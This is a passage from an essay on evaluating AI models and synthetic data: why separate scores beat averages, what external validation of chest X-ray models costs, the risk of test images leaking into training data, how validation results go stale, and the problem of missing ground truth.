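The study would report the gain and each of these measures as separate scores out of 100, because an average can hide a low score. A dataset that scored 95 for gain, realism and disclosure but 35 for harm would average 80, the same as one that scored 80 for everything. A hospital with many elderly patients needs to know which of the two it is buying. Averaging would also lower the score of data that is odd but useful, such as the rewritten web pages full of wrong equations.

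Even realism alone is too broad for a single score. *MIMESIS* (2026) warns that a simulated user can match people's writing style without making tasks as hard for an agent as people do. In its tests, the agent's success rates with users played by GPT-5.5 differed from its success rates with people by an average of 18.8 points across groups of tasks of different difficulty. With a simulator trained to behave more like real users, the average difference was 6.9 points.

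### Objections to external validation

External validation takes a lot of expert time. If two radiologists each spend three minutes on an image, labelling 1,300 images takes 130 hours. That is reasonable for a product that hospitals will rely on, but too much for a student project. A smaller study can still be useful, since 200 cases are enough to detect a gain of about 7.5 points. Where machines can do a first round of scoring, that round costs almost nothing. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that scoring 68,371 chatbot responses with a small language model cost about six dollars.

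The training runs are a bigger obstacle. A developer of a very large language model can't afford to train it ten times, so it will have to compare smaller models and accept some doubt about whether the result applies to the large one.

Once the X-rays are public, they can also end up in the next model's training data. The team could instead keep the images private and publish whether each model was right on each numbered case, which would let others recheck the statistics. None of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with case-by-case results for the tasks it relied on. Outsiders couldn't check the labels without the images, so the team should let a few independent radiologists examine a sample. It should also draw new cases for each later study.

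Validation results can become outdated when patient populations or models change. Kutzner and colleagues note that validation evidence goes out of date quickly because companies update their models without notice. The team should therefore report the date and exact model version with the result, and repeat the study after any major change. Between studies, a hospital whose share of patients over 80 rises can estimate a new overall score by reweighting the subgroup results.

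The objection that some fields have no agreed ground truth is harder to answer. In the sepsis case, two reasonable teams used different definitions. A study can fix several definitions in advance and report the gain under each, and a gain that appears under all of them is much more convincing. For X-rays, a later CT scan can settle some disagreements. There may be no comparable check for the quality of an essay or a therapist's reply, and Arawjo warns that statistical correction can't create agreement among raters. Researchers can instead measure a consequence, such as patients' symptoms three months later. If they can't do that, they should report whose judgement the model matches and make no claim about accuracy.

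An external test at one convenient hospital is only another benchmark. Epic's first model had AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 at outside hospitals, so a single site could have made it look useless or quite good. A random sample of hospitals and patients from a named population is more like an opinion poll. It estimates the error rate in that population with a known margin of error, and a mark that one hospital's machine leaves on its images can have little effect on the result. But this sample would also become only another benchmark if developers started choosing their training data by their scores on the same 1,300 images.
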